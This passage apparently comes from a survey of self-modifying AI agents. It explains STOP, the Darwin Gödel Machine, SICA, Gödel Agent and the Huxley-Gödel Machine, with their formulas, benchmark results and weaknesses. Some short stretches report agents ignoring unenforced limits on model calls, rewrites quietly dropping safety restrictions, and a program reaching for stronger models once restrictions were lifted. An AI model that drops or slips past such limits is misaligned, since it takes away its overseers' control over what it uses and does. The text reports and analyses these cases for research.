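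Schmidhuber's argument from a single life is therefore much weaker for these systems. It still applies to irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, and to the long-term effects of a change. A short trial measures how well an agent solves tasks now, but a self-modifying agent's changes also affect its later changes. To measure those effects, researchers have to let a copy keep modifying itself for many rounds, which takes far more computation than one trial. The success-story algorithm included these effects automatically because its measurements continued for as long as a change survived. STOP uses short trials and relies on the assumption that they indicate long-term value.

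### An improver that works on itself

STOP treats the writing of a scaffold as one more programming task. A task consists of a utility function *u* and a first solution *s*, usually a simple program. An improver *I* is a scaffold that takes both, together with a language model *L*, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The new solution should score much higher than the old one. The improver can run the utility function to score a solution, and it can pass the model a written description of the function, usually its source code.

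An improver is itself a piece of program text, so it can also serve as the solution *s*. It then needs a utility function that scores improvers. Zelikman and colleagues call theirs the meta-utility and write it as *û*. For a set *D* of tasks, it is the average score of the solutions that the improver produces:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × the sum of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D

Here |D| is the number of tasks. If an improver works on three tasks and its solutions score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its meta-utility is 0.7. In each round, STOP applies the current improver to its own code, with the meta-utility as the goal:

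I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

The formula has the same form as the one for ordinary tasks.

| | Ordinary task | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | *u*, for example the share of puzzles solved | *û*, the average score of the improver's solutions |
| Text to improve | *s*, a program that solves puzzles | I_(t−1), the improver's own code |
| Result | A new puzzle-solving program | I_t, the next improver |

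Human programmers wrote the first one, *I*₀, which they call the seed improver. It does the following:

1. It writes a request that contains the current solution and the description of the utility function, and asks for a creative improvement.
2. It sends the request to the language model and collects several candidate solutions.
3. It scores them with the utility function and returns the best.

When the seed improver works on itself, each candidate is a new improver. To score a candidate, STOP has to run it on every task in *D*, and each run makes further calls to the model. With five tasks, ten candidates and ten calls per run, scoring takes 500 calls in a single round. This is practical only if the model and the scoring are fast and cheap to run.

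The tasks in *D* are a sample, but what matters is an improver's average score on all tasks of the same kind. Zelikman and colleagues prove that the sample average will probably be close to this overall average if the sample is large enough. For improvers of up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, their bound requires about 460,000 independent tasks to be 95% sure that no improver's average is off by 0.1 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number is this high because the bound covers every possible program of that length. For one improver chosen before the test, 185 tasks would be enough. STOP falls between these cases because it examines only a few candidates but chooses among them by their scores.

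### What STOP can rewrite

The improver can call the functions *u* and *û* but cannot edit them. The rule that picks the winner is part of the improver, so the language model can rewrite it along with the rest of the code. In the seed, this rule returns the best solution. No step outside the improver compares I_t with I_(t−1) and rejects I_t if it scores lower. An improver with a bad selection rule can therefore be replaced by a worse successor, even when the scores are correct. A Gödel machine can also replace its acceptance rule, but at first it needs a proof that the replacement is worthwhile.

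GPT-4, the language model in the main experiments, rewrote the selection rule. It most often proposed beam search, which keeps several of the best solutions and develops each further. It also proposed simulated annealing, which accepts worse solutions often at the beginning and rarely towards the end, so that the search doesn't get stuck too early. One improver, after ten rounds, kept its three best solutions and sometimes prompted the model for more random answers. It adjusted how often it did this according to how many improvements such answers had produced, and it stopped when it made no progress.

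Another proposal was to improve a program one part at a time. Suppose a program has five separate parts and the model gets each one right half the time. About 3% of complete attempts are then fully correct, and ten attempts have a 27% chance of including at least one. But the ten attempts almost certainly include a correct version of every part, so an improver can do much better by combining parts from different attempts.

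Some of these methods resemble scaffolds that researchers published after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. Many others were unworkable. For example, several genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution by mutating and combining solutions, changed random characters in a program, which almost never produces working code.

### The parity experiment

Zelikman and colleagues chose parity with noise because they wanted a problem that was hard, quick to test, and obscure enough that the model could not have learned the answer from the internet. As in Lu's example, a hidden rule checks whether an odd number of selected digits are 1. A program has to work out the rule from training examples of ten-bit strings, some with wrong answers, and predict the correct answers for new strings within a short time limit.

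If the answers were reliable, a standard method for solving equations would find the rule. Noise makes the problem much harder, and computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for long strings. With ten bits, there are only 1,024 possible rules, so a good program can still succeed. A program that guesses gets about half the answers right.

The utility function measured a program's average accuracy on the 20 puzzles mentioned earlier, which were separate from the 50 held-out ones. Because GPT-4's answers vary, the set *D* contained five identical copies of the task, and the meta-utility averaged the same improver's five attempts. When an improver rewrote itself, its request to the model did not mention parity, so the model could not write a parity solver into the improver on purpose. Selection could still favour improvers that happened to suit this problem.

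With GPT-4, the seed improver scored 61%. The average score on the held-out puzzles across five independent runs rose over the first one to three rounds of self-improvement. A single request to the model without any scoring reached 57.7%, excluding attempts that ended in an error. A simple hand-written loop that repeatedly requested improvements until it had used up its allowance reached 64.2%. Although there were only five runs, they showed that a language model from 2023 could improve code that called it.

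The same procedure made things worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, in 25 runs each. GPT-3.5 started higher than GPT-4, at 65%, mainly because GPT-4 tended to write more complicated programs that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5's average then fell, and only 12% of its runs achieved a gain of at least 3%. Its ideas were reasonable but badly implemented. One of its methods replaced bits of text at random, with a small probability per line, which did little harm to a short puzzle solver but damaged the longer improver. In other runs, most of the proposals were harmful, and the winning improver returned its input unchanged, so progress stopped. Mixtral's score fell more slowly because most of its edits were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

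These results show how much a test-based system depends on the model that proposes changes. The scoring was the same for all three models, but the system could select only from the candidates each model wrote. The selection rule was part of the code the models rewrote, so a model that programmed poorly could also damage it.

### Transfer to other tasks

An improver that had merely adapted to the parity problem should do no better than the seed elsewhere. The researchers took one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs, after four rounds, and applied it without further changes to five other tasks:

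| Task | First solution | With the seed improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String Grid Distance, a competition problem about rearranging text | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment, placing facilities at the lowest cost | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut, splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the divide | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
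| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver beat the seed on all five tasks, so it had not just adapted to the parity puzzles. The gains ranged from 1.5 percentage points for quadratic assignment to almost 54 for 3-SAT. But the evidence concerns only one improver, which the researchers picked because it had done well. The table also compares it only with the seed. The simple hand-written loop had beaten the seed by about three points on the parity problem, and it might have beaten the seed on these tasks too.

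### How STOP failed

STOP's scores were not guaranteed to rise in every round, even with GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues give two reasons. One is chance, since the model may write poor candidates in a given round or a candidate may score well by luck. The other is that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself. STOP assumes that the two skills usually go together, and the meta-utility measures only the first. For example, an improver that is excellent at fixing short programs but often breaks long ones could score well on the puzzles and then damage its own code in the next round.

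A bad round can also lead to further decline, since the damaged improver writes the next version. The success-story algorithm would return to an earlier policy once rewards slowed. STOP keeps only one improver at a time and has no procedure for going back, unless an improver contains one.

Another failure came from the scoring. In the first version of the parity experiment, the utility function divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test strings. Some programs returned their predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the computation produced an "accuracy" of more than 1000% instead of stopping with an error.

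A mismatch of this kind can make a program compare every prediction with every correct answer, instead of only its own. With 30 test strings, that gives 900 comparisons. If half of them match by chance, the formula divides 450 by 30 and gives 1500%. STOP would rank such a program above one that solved every puzzle. The improver had not edited the utility function, so protecting the function from edits did not prevent the error. The researchers could see that a figure above 100% was impossible, but a similar bug that produced 95% would have been much harder to notice.

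Selection also favored programs that ignored unenforced limits on the number of calls to the model and the utility function. Most of the early programs kept to these limits, but those that didn't scored higher. When the limits were written into the seed improver's request to the model, later versions often left them out, supposedly to simplify the code, so the researchers moved them to the description of the utility function. In a separate check of 10,000 rewrites of the seed improver, under 1% dropped a safety restriction.

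STOP never changes the language model itself, which Zelikman and colleagues regarded as a fundamental limitation. They also did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts wrote by hand at the time.

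## The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can damage every later version. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) by Jenny Zhang and colleagues keeps every version that still works and can build on any of them. Its test tasks are also closer to self-modification than STOP's parity puzzles, because they involve writing and editing ordinary software.

### One iteration

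The DGM starts with one coding agent, written in Python and simple on purpose. It has one tool for running commands and one for files, which can only show or overwrite a whole file at a time. The system puts the agent in an archive and then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for some agents than for others.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It lists possible improvements and writes up one of them as a feature request.
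3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The altered copy is the child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

In their overview, Zhang and colleagues describe the parent agent as analysing its own logs. In the experiments, o1 analysed the logs and chose each change, which the agent then carried out. They used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had, and they see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't do the analysis itself.

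The request to o1 also contains the benchmark's private tests, which the parent never sees while it works on a task. o1's proposals could therefore put answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues instructed o1 to propose features that would help with any project, and they found no sign of memorised answers when they read through the logs and changes.

The agent can rewrite its own tools, instructions and way of working, but not how the system picks parents, maintains the archive or scores the children.

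### How the system picks a parent

The odds depend on the share of test tasks an agent has solved, α, and on the number of its children that work, *n*. The system calculates a weight *w* for each agent:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

w = s × h

Here e is the constant 2.718…, the factor *s* is larger for agents with higher scores, and *h* is larger for agents with fewer children so far. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The system leaves out any agent with a perfect score.

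Suppose the archive holds only two agents. A has solved 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while B has solved 30% and has none.

| | Tasks solved | Working children | *s* | *h* | *w* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 46% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 54% |

B is slightly more likely to become the parent, although it is clearly the weaker agent. A's chance was 81% before it had any children.

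Under the formula, the odds rise more steeply with performance than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they call the two roughly proportional. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks has more than ten times the *s* of one that solves 20%. An agent that solves nothing still has a small chance, because its *s* is 0.007.

### Why a worse child can stay

Step 5 does not depend on the benchmark score. If a parent solves 30% of its tasks and its child solves 15%, the child still enters the archive as long as it works. The low score only makes it less likely to be chosen as a parent later.

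A Gödel machine could accept a program that does worse at first only if it had proved that later rewards would make up for the loss. The DGM requires no evidence of benefit before it stores a child. Because the child does not replace its parent, a useless one wastes only the resources used to test it and a few later turns as a parent.

Zhang and colleagues keep weak agents because a change that lowers the score now may make a better one possible later. In their main run, the line of descent from the first agent to the best one includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, created at iterations 4 and 56. Each had a later descendant that beat all its predecessors. A rule that accepted only improvements would have cut off this line at iteration 4.

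Under such a rule, the system might have reached an equally good agent by another route, and a single run can't show whether it would have. Some of each dip may also be chance, because an agent's score varies from one test to the next. But real dips are plausible too. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same idea, such as a more precise editing tool, led to very different scores. An agent may therefore implement a good idea poorly, and a later agent can fix it.

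### Tests on 10, 60 and 200 tasks

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and private tests check whether the agent's changes solve the problem. Human reviewers chose tasks that were all solvable.

Running every child on every task would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues tested in stages:

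- Every child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit a codebase.
- A child that passes this check attempts 50 more.
- If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and is among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.

Zhang and colleagues therefore run the expensive 200-task test only on agents that may be the best so far. They chose the 40% threshold after seeing how much scores varied in early runs.

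The 200 tasks come from only three projects. Django, a toolkit for building websites, accounts for 153 of them, including all of the first 10. The others are from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and Astropy, which is for astronomers. A high score therefore mostly shows skill at repairing Django.

The second benchmark, Polyglot, has 225 exercises in six programming languages. Most require a new solution in a single file, so they involve less editing of existing code. The first stage again had 10 tasks, and agents that solved more than 40% of them went on to a set of 50. Each agent had one attempt at each task and never saw the test results, whereas the public Polyglot leaderboard allows a second attempt after feedback.

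### Results after 80 iterations

Each run produced 80 new agents. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both modified the agents and attempted the test tasks, and the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also modified the agents, but the faster and cheaper o3-mini attempted the test tasks. The best score on the 50-task set rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

The improvements were ones a human programmer might have thought of. One let the agent view selected lines of a file. Another made it edit a file by replacing one exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and rejected the edit if that text occurred more than once. A third made the agent start again, for up to three attempts in total, if its solution was empty or changed only test files. Later versions tried a task several times and used a language model to pick the best attempt.

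Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with OpenHands, which in April 2025 was the best open-source agent on the benchmark among those whose results the organisers had reproduced. With the same Claude model, OpenHands solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, two more tasks than the DGM's best agent. The DGM had started with two basic tools and nearly matched a leading agent designed by hand. It still trailed the best commercial systems, whose code is not public.

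### The gain was smaller on the full Polyglot set

The search was guided by agents' scores on the 50 Polyglot tasks, so an agent could score high partly because it suited those tasks or got lucky. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the first agent and the best one on all 225 tasks.

| | First agent | Best agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks that guided the search | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 points |
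| All 225 tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 points |

The first agent did equally well on the 50 tasks and the full set, which suggests that the 50 were not unusually easy. The best agent did 7.3 points worse on the full set than on the 50. That drop understates the difference between its performance on the original tasks and on new ones, because the full set includes the original 50. If the best agent solved the same number of those 50 again, it solved about 29% of the other 175, compared with 14% for the first agent. The gain on new tasks was then about 14 points, or three fifths of the gain on the original 50.

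The improvement is therefore real, but the score that guided the search overstates it. This could be because the system picked the highest of many variable scores, which favours lucky ones, and because the features may have suited the 50 tasks better than others. The figures don't separate these two effects.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the whole Polyglot run, and three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The search therefore reliably reaches about 40% on the tasks that guide it, but these scores don't show how the agents from the extra runs would do on other tasks.

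The paper reports no evaluation on the remaining 300 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 50.0% score comes from tasks that were used to select the agent, and o1 could read the tests for any of those tasks it diagnosed. If the score is inflated as much as on Polyglot, the true gain is well below 30 points.

### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran three simpler versions of the system to find out which parts matter. In the first, the original agent made every modification, so improvements to the agents could not help with later changes. The second had no archive, and each new agent came from the latest one that worked. The third kept the archive but always picked the best agent as the parent.

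| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress on SWE-bench Verified and none on Polyglot. As in STOP, a poor modification produced a poor agent, which then had to make the next modification.

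Self-modification made less difference than the archive. When the original agent made all the changes, scores rose by 19 points on SWE-bench Verified and 14 on Polyglot, about three fifths of the full system's gains, so most of the improvement did not depend on agents getting better at changing themselves. But this version improved mainly in the early iterations, then slowed, so the advantage of self-modification might grow in a longer run.

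The comparison has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also gave each version the same number of iterations, 80, rather than the same budget. On SWE-bench Verified, the full system cost about $22,000, while the first two simpler versions cost about $10,000 each.

### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

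The new features should be of little use to other models if they only compensated for one model's habits. To test this, Zhang and colleagues put different models into the first agent and the best one, without further modifications. The table starts with the model that solved the test tasks during each search.

| Benchmark | Model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
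| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The features from the SWE-bench run helped all three models, and helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than the model used in the search. The Polyglot results are much weaker. Each Claude model solved only about three more tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance, although Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise. The Polyglot search seems to have fixed problems that o3-mini had with the first agent but the Claude models did not have.

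The choice of model mattered more than self-modification. The unmodified first agent solved 32.0% of the Polyglot tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the agent using o3-mini solved 30.7% after 80 iterations of self-modification.

The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although nobody had tested its ancestors on that benchmark. This was twice the first agent's score and almost as high as the score of the agent from the Polyglot run. The Polyglot agent reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. When the DGM searched on Python exercises alone, it produced an agent that did about as well in other programming languages as one from a search on all six languages.

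The transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is the best evidence that the DGM found generally useful features. The main discoveries of that run included better editing tools, which should help with almost any programming task.

### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

Like STOP, the DGM relies on a proxy for skill at self-improvement. It scores agents on programming tasks and gives those that score well more opportunities to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe the link between programming and self-improvement as a key assumption. It is more plausible here than in STOP, because modifying a coding agent means editing a software project, which is what SWE-bench tests.

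The number of new agents that still worked supports the assumption. In the full DGM, 41 of 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the original agent made all the changes. The more advanced agents apparently broke their own code less often. The share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents modified themselves but hardly improved.

This evidence is indirect, and a child that works is not necessarily better than its parent. A direct test, which Zhang and colleagues did not run, would take agents with different benchmark scores, have each make many changes to the same starting agent, and compare the results. If the assumption is right, the higher-scoring agents should produce better children.

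Their Polyglot results do not fit the assumption well. The test scores measured how well agents worked with o3-mini, but the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves. With Claude, the best agent was hardly better at Polyglot than the first, and it gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. Yet self-modification seemed to help, since the full system reached 38.0% and the version with a fixed modifier reached 28.0%. Either small gains in coding ability made a large difference to self-modification, or something other than coding ability did, or the 10-point difference was partly chance.

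Programming skill is also only one part of self-improvement. Another is deciding what to change, which the DGM left to o1. The benchmark did not measure o1's skill at this, and the DGM could not improve it. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* paper similarly warns that a model specialised in coding may be worse at self-improvement if its general reasoning is weaker.

Other researchers have since questioned the link more directly. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) summarises two papers from the same year. One treats the ability to write scaffold updates as separate from the ability to benefit from them. The other found that automatically evolved scaffolds may do no better than giving the model more computation for each task, and that they can fit their test tasks too closely.

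The second finding matters for the DGM because some of its improvements give the model more computation. An agent that makes several attempts and picks the best will solve more tasks even if each attempt is no better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents generally cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. They don't compare the best agent with the first agent given the same amount of computation, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better tools and how much from extra attempts.

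### Two weeks and $22,000

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost $22,000, most of which probably went on tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $350. Testing 41 working agents therefore cost roughly $14,000, not counting further tests for those that moved on to 200 tasks. On Polyglot, testing an agent on 60 tasks with o3-mini cost $5.

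Zhang and colleagues argue that the cost is reasonable compared with the salaries of the engineers who build leading coding agents by hand. But the DGM performed about as well as OpenHands, which anyone could already download, so the run demonstrated the method without producing a better product. The comparison would favour the DGM only if longer runs continued to improve, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether they would.

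In principle, an agent could rewrite the program that trains its language model, but it would have to train a new model to test each change. Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because of the computation required. They also limited the goal to coding, apart from a small case study on reducing a model's false statements.

### Building only on the best version

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), came out a month before the DGM and takes a simpler approach. It also keeps an archive of all versions, but the best version so far always produces the next one. That version reads the archive and improves the agent's code, and unlike the DGM's agents, it also chooses what to change.

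SICA's utility function includes cost and time as well as the benchmark score:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

The score lies between 0 and 1. Neither of the other terms can fall below zero, and the system halves the total if the agent exceeds the five-minute limit. A correct solution that costs $2 and takes 150 seconds scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825.

With these weights, a correct solution that costs $10 and takes almost five minutes earns about 0.5, the same as an immediate failure that costs nothing. The formula discourages gaining points through extra attempts, as the DGM tends to do, but it could also favour an agent that gives up early on difficult tasks.

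Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000. Most of the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for difficult reasoning. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 17% to 53%, though not steadily:

| Iteration | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 17% | 22% | 38% | 27% | 47% | 44% | 27% | 53% | 51% |

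The fall to 27% at iteration 13 had no lasting effect, because the system could start the next attempt from an earlier version. Its improvements, such as the ability to edit parts of files and find where a program defines a given name, resembled the DGM's.

The starting score was probably too low. Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute limit held the first agent back on long tasks. They also note that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing, so part of the improvement came from fitting more work into five minutes. The 53% is also the highest of 16 scores on the same 50 tasks, so it is probably inflated for the same reason as the DGM's score on its 50 Polyglot tasks.

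SICA hardly improved at mathematics and science questions. On two such benchmarks, o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%, while the first agent, which could pass questions to o3-mini, averaged 76% across the two. The agent often did just that. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning aids it later added to itself interrupted a model that already reasoned well on its own. A scaffold helps most when the model needs tools and organisation, as in a large software project.

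Robeyns and colleagues also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. An agent that began with a poor idea, such as storing the contents of open files, tended to produce variations on it. The DGM's random choice of parents is meant to avoid this, and Zhang and colleagues found that always choosing the best agent as the parent lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by about 10 points. That version copied SICA's rule for choosing a parent but not its utility function or its more elaborate first agent, which had several sub-agents and a supervisor that checked every 30 seconds whether the work was stuck. SICA's score of 53% came from different tasks and a different starting point, so it does not contradict this result.

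### A program that edits itself while it runs

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-modifying program with no separate acceptance test for changes. The program changes its own functions in memory while it is running, so changes take effect without a restart. Its language model can read the program's code, test the current version on practice questions, rewrite any part of the code, or begin another round. The model receives the test scores, but no fixed rule forces it to undo a change that lowers them.

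Yin and colleagues tested Gödel Agent on four sets of questions, with GPT-3.5 giving the answers in the final tests. On mathematics problems in several languages, a standard prompt to reason step by step scored 28.0%, Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed agent designs new ones, scored 53.4%, and Gödel Agent scored 64.2%. On the other three sets, Gödel Agent beat Meta Agent Search by at most 1.5 points.

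When Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions, the mathematics score rose to 90.6%, mainly because the program had started using stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. This did not make the program itself better at solving problems. In the Game of 24, a number puzzle, the program failed six times to improve its use of the language model. It then replaced the model with an ordinary search algorithm, which solved every puzzle.

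Yin and colleagues tested the reliability of the process by running it 100 times on the mathematics problems. The score fell temporarily in 92 runs, and 14 runs ended below the starting score. Four runs stopped unexpectedly, usually because the program, while editing the code it was running, had damaged the part that makes further changes.

In the DGM, such an accident affects only a child, which the system then discards. About half of the DGM's children could no longer edit code, so a system that replaced each parent with its child would soon have halted. Gödel Agent did better than this partly because it caught errors and passed them to the model for the next attempt. Without this error handling, its mathematics score fell from 64.2% to 49.4%.

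### The scores by 2026 standards

The DGM's scores were respectable in early 2025 but are low today. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) lists results from later systems, including the Mendel Gödel Machine, which reached 78.3% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% on Polyglot using a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. SWE-bench is also so well known that newer models have probably seen some of its tasks in training, so better programming may not account for all of the increase.

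Newer models can score higher even with very little scaffolding. Darzi and colleagues used a basic program that writes a solution, runs the tests and tries once more. On 145 held-out Polyglot tasks, it scored 22.0% with GPT-4o and 57.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. The second attempt makes this test easier than the DGM's, so these scores are not directly comparable with the DGM's 30.7%. Within the experiment, changing the model added 35 points, while the best of three ways of searching for a better scaffold added 6 points with GPT-4o and 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

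## Judging a change by its descendants

A Gödel machine's proof covers everything that follows a rewrite, including later rewrites, while a benchmark score only measures how many tasks the present version of an agent solves. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and SICA both use such scores to choose which agent to modify next. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, instead judge an agent by the agents that descend from it.

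### A weaker parent with better descendants

Suppose a search starts with agent S, which produces two children, A and B. The search then builds on both and tests some agents more than others.

| Agent | Parent | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | none | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| A | S | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| A1 | A | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| A2 | A | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| B | S | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| B1 | B | 12 of 20 | 60% |
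| B2 | B1 | 28 of 40 | 70% |

B turned out to be the better parent, although A looked better when only S, A and B existed. Both of A's children did worse than A, while B's line reached 70%. A might have gained its points from a long list of special cases that made its code hard to change. B might have rewritten its file editor, a change that solved few extra tasks at first but made later modifications less likely to break something.

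### Clade-metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues took the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley and named their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), after him. In the example, B's clade consists of B, B1 and B2.

The clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent *a* is the expected quality of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

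CMP(a) = E [ highest U(a′) among all agents a′ in the clade of a at the end ]

U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ really solves, and E is the average over the ways the rest of the search might go. If the search selects its final agent by an imperfect score, CMP is based on the agent the search would select, which may not be the best one. CMP therefore depends on the search method and the remaining budget as well as the agent. B's rewritten editor would help little if the search could make only one more modification.

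Nobody can calculate this average over possible futures, so HGM estimates it from the tests run so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade of a ÷ all tests run in the clade of a

For A, this is (11 + 4 + 5) ÷ 40 = 50%. For B, it is (9 + 12 + 28) ÷ 80 = 61%. A's own score is 10 points higher than B's, but its estimated CMP is 11 points lower.

The estimate is an average over the clade, whereas CMP concerns the best agent in it. Suppose one agent in a clade passes 90% of its tests and nine others pass 20%. With 10 tests each, the estimate is 27%, lower than for a clade in which every agent passes 50%. HGM reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often. If the good agent gets 100 tests and the others get five each, the estimate rises to 99 ÷ 145 = 68%.

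The estimate also uses only past results. For an agent without descendants, it is the agent's own score, so HGM is no better than the DGM at identifying a promising new agent until that agent has children.

### Choosing a parent by random draws

A clade that has passed two tests out of three has the same estimated pass rate as one that has passed 40 out of 60, but the estimate is much less certain. HGM accounts for this with Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. For each agent, it draws a random number from the range of pass rates that are plausible given its clade's results. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. A clade with few tests has a wider range, so it still has a chance of a high draw.

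The draws come from a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion:

draw for a ~ Beta( τ × (1 + passes in the clade), τ × (1 + failures in the clade) )

The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and grows. At τ = 1, A's draw would be higher than B's about one time in eight, compared with almost three times in four if HGM used only each agent's own results. When a tenth of the budget remains, τ is 10 and the draws fall in much narrower ranges, so A's would almost never be higher. HGM therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the best clades towards the end.

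### Creating and testing agents separately

The DGM tests each child right after creating it, and a child that passes the first check always attempts 60 tasks. HGM decides what to do next after each task. It can give one more task to any agent in the archive, so it can drop a child that fails its first nine tasks and return to an older agent. It also uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test, but with the agent's own results instead of the clade's.

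HGM creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests run so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800, by which point each agent has had an average of 15 tests. If every working child were given 60 tests, 800 tests would cover only about 13 agents.

Several processors can work at once, each starting a new job as soon as it finishes the last. This saves time but distorts the early scores, because easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks and then do much worse. The distortion had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but the average agent gets far fewer.

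At the end, HGM ranks agents by a chosen percentile of the plausible range for each agent's own pass rate. If the percentile is low, an agent that passed two tests out of two ranks below one that passed 45 out of 60.

### What a perfect CMP oracle would achieve

Wang and colleagues connect CMP to the original Gödel machine with a theorem. It concerns a CMP oracle, an imaginary source that gives the true CMP of every agent. Their Theorem 1 states that access to this oracle is sufficient to implement the Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

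- Only the final agent's score counts, and the machine earns no reward before the end.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it attempts the task or what happened before.
- Proofs cost nothing.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of budget.

The full proof also assumes a known, finite budget and a complete set of axioms that includes full knowledge of the utility function.

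In this setting, the machine has a current agent, the parent, and one modified version, the child. It either accepts the child as the next parent or rejects it and keeps the current one. It then creates a new child from the agent it kept, and it can never return to one it has discarded. When the budget runs out, it outputs the last parent or the last child.

Everything that follows a choice therefore happens within the chosen agent's clade, so that agent's CMP equals the expected final score. Suppose a child scores 58% and its parent 52%, but the oracle gives the child a CMP of 60% and the parent one of 65%. The machine should reject the child despite its higher score. By always choosing the agent with the higher CMP, the machine makes the same decisions as a Gödel machine that could prove which choice was better.

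The theorem is correct but follows almost directly from the definitions, because the oracle supplies the quantity that the machine would otherwise need a proof about. The assumptions remove the main difficulties of the original design. Proofs are assumed to use no resources, which eliminates the enormous search times of BIOPS, and the axioms are assumed to be complete, so every true improvement can be proved. Trials are repeatable and reward comes only at the end, so the machine no longer has a single life in which every step of searching loses it reward. The rule for choosing between parent and child is also fixed, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite its own acceptance rule.

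What remains is that CMP, like the target theorem, counts later modifications, which benchmark scores ignore.

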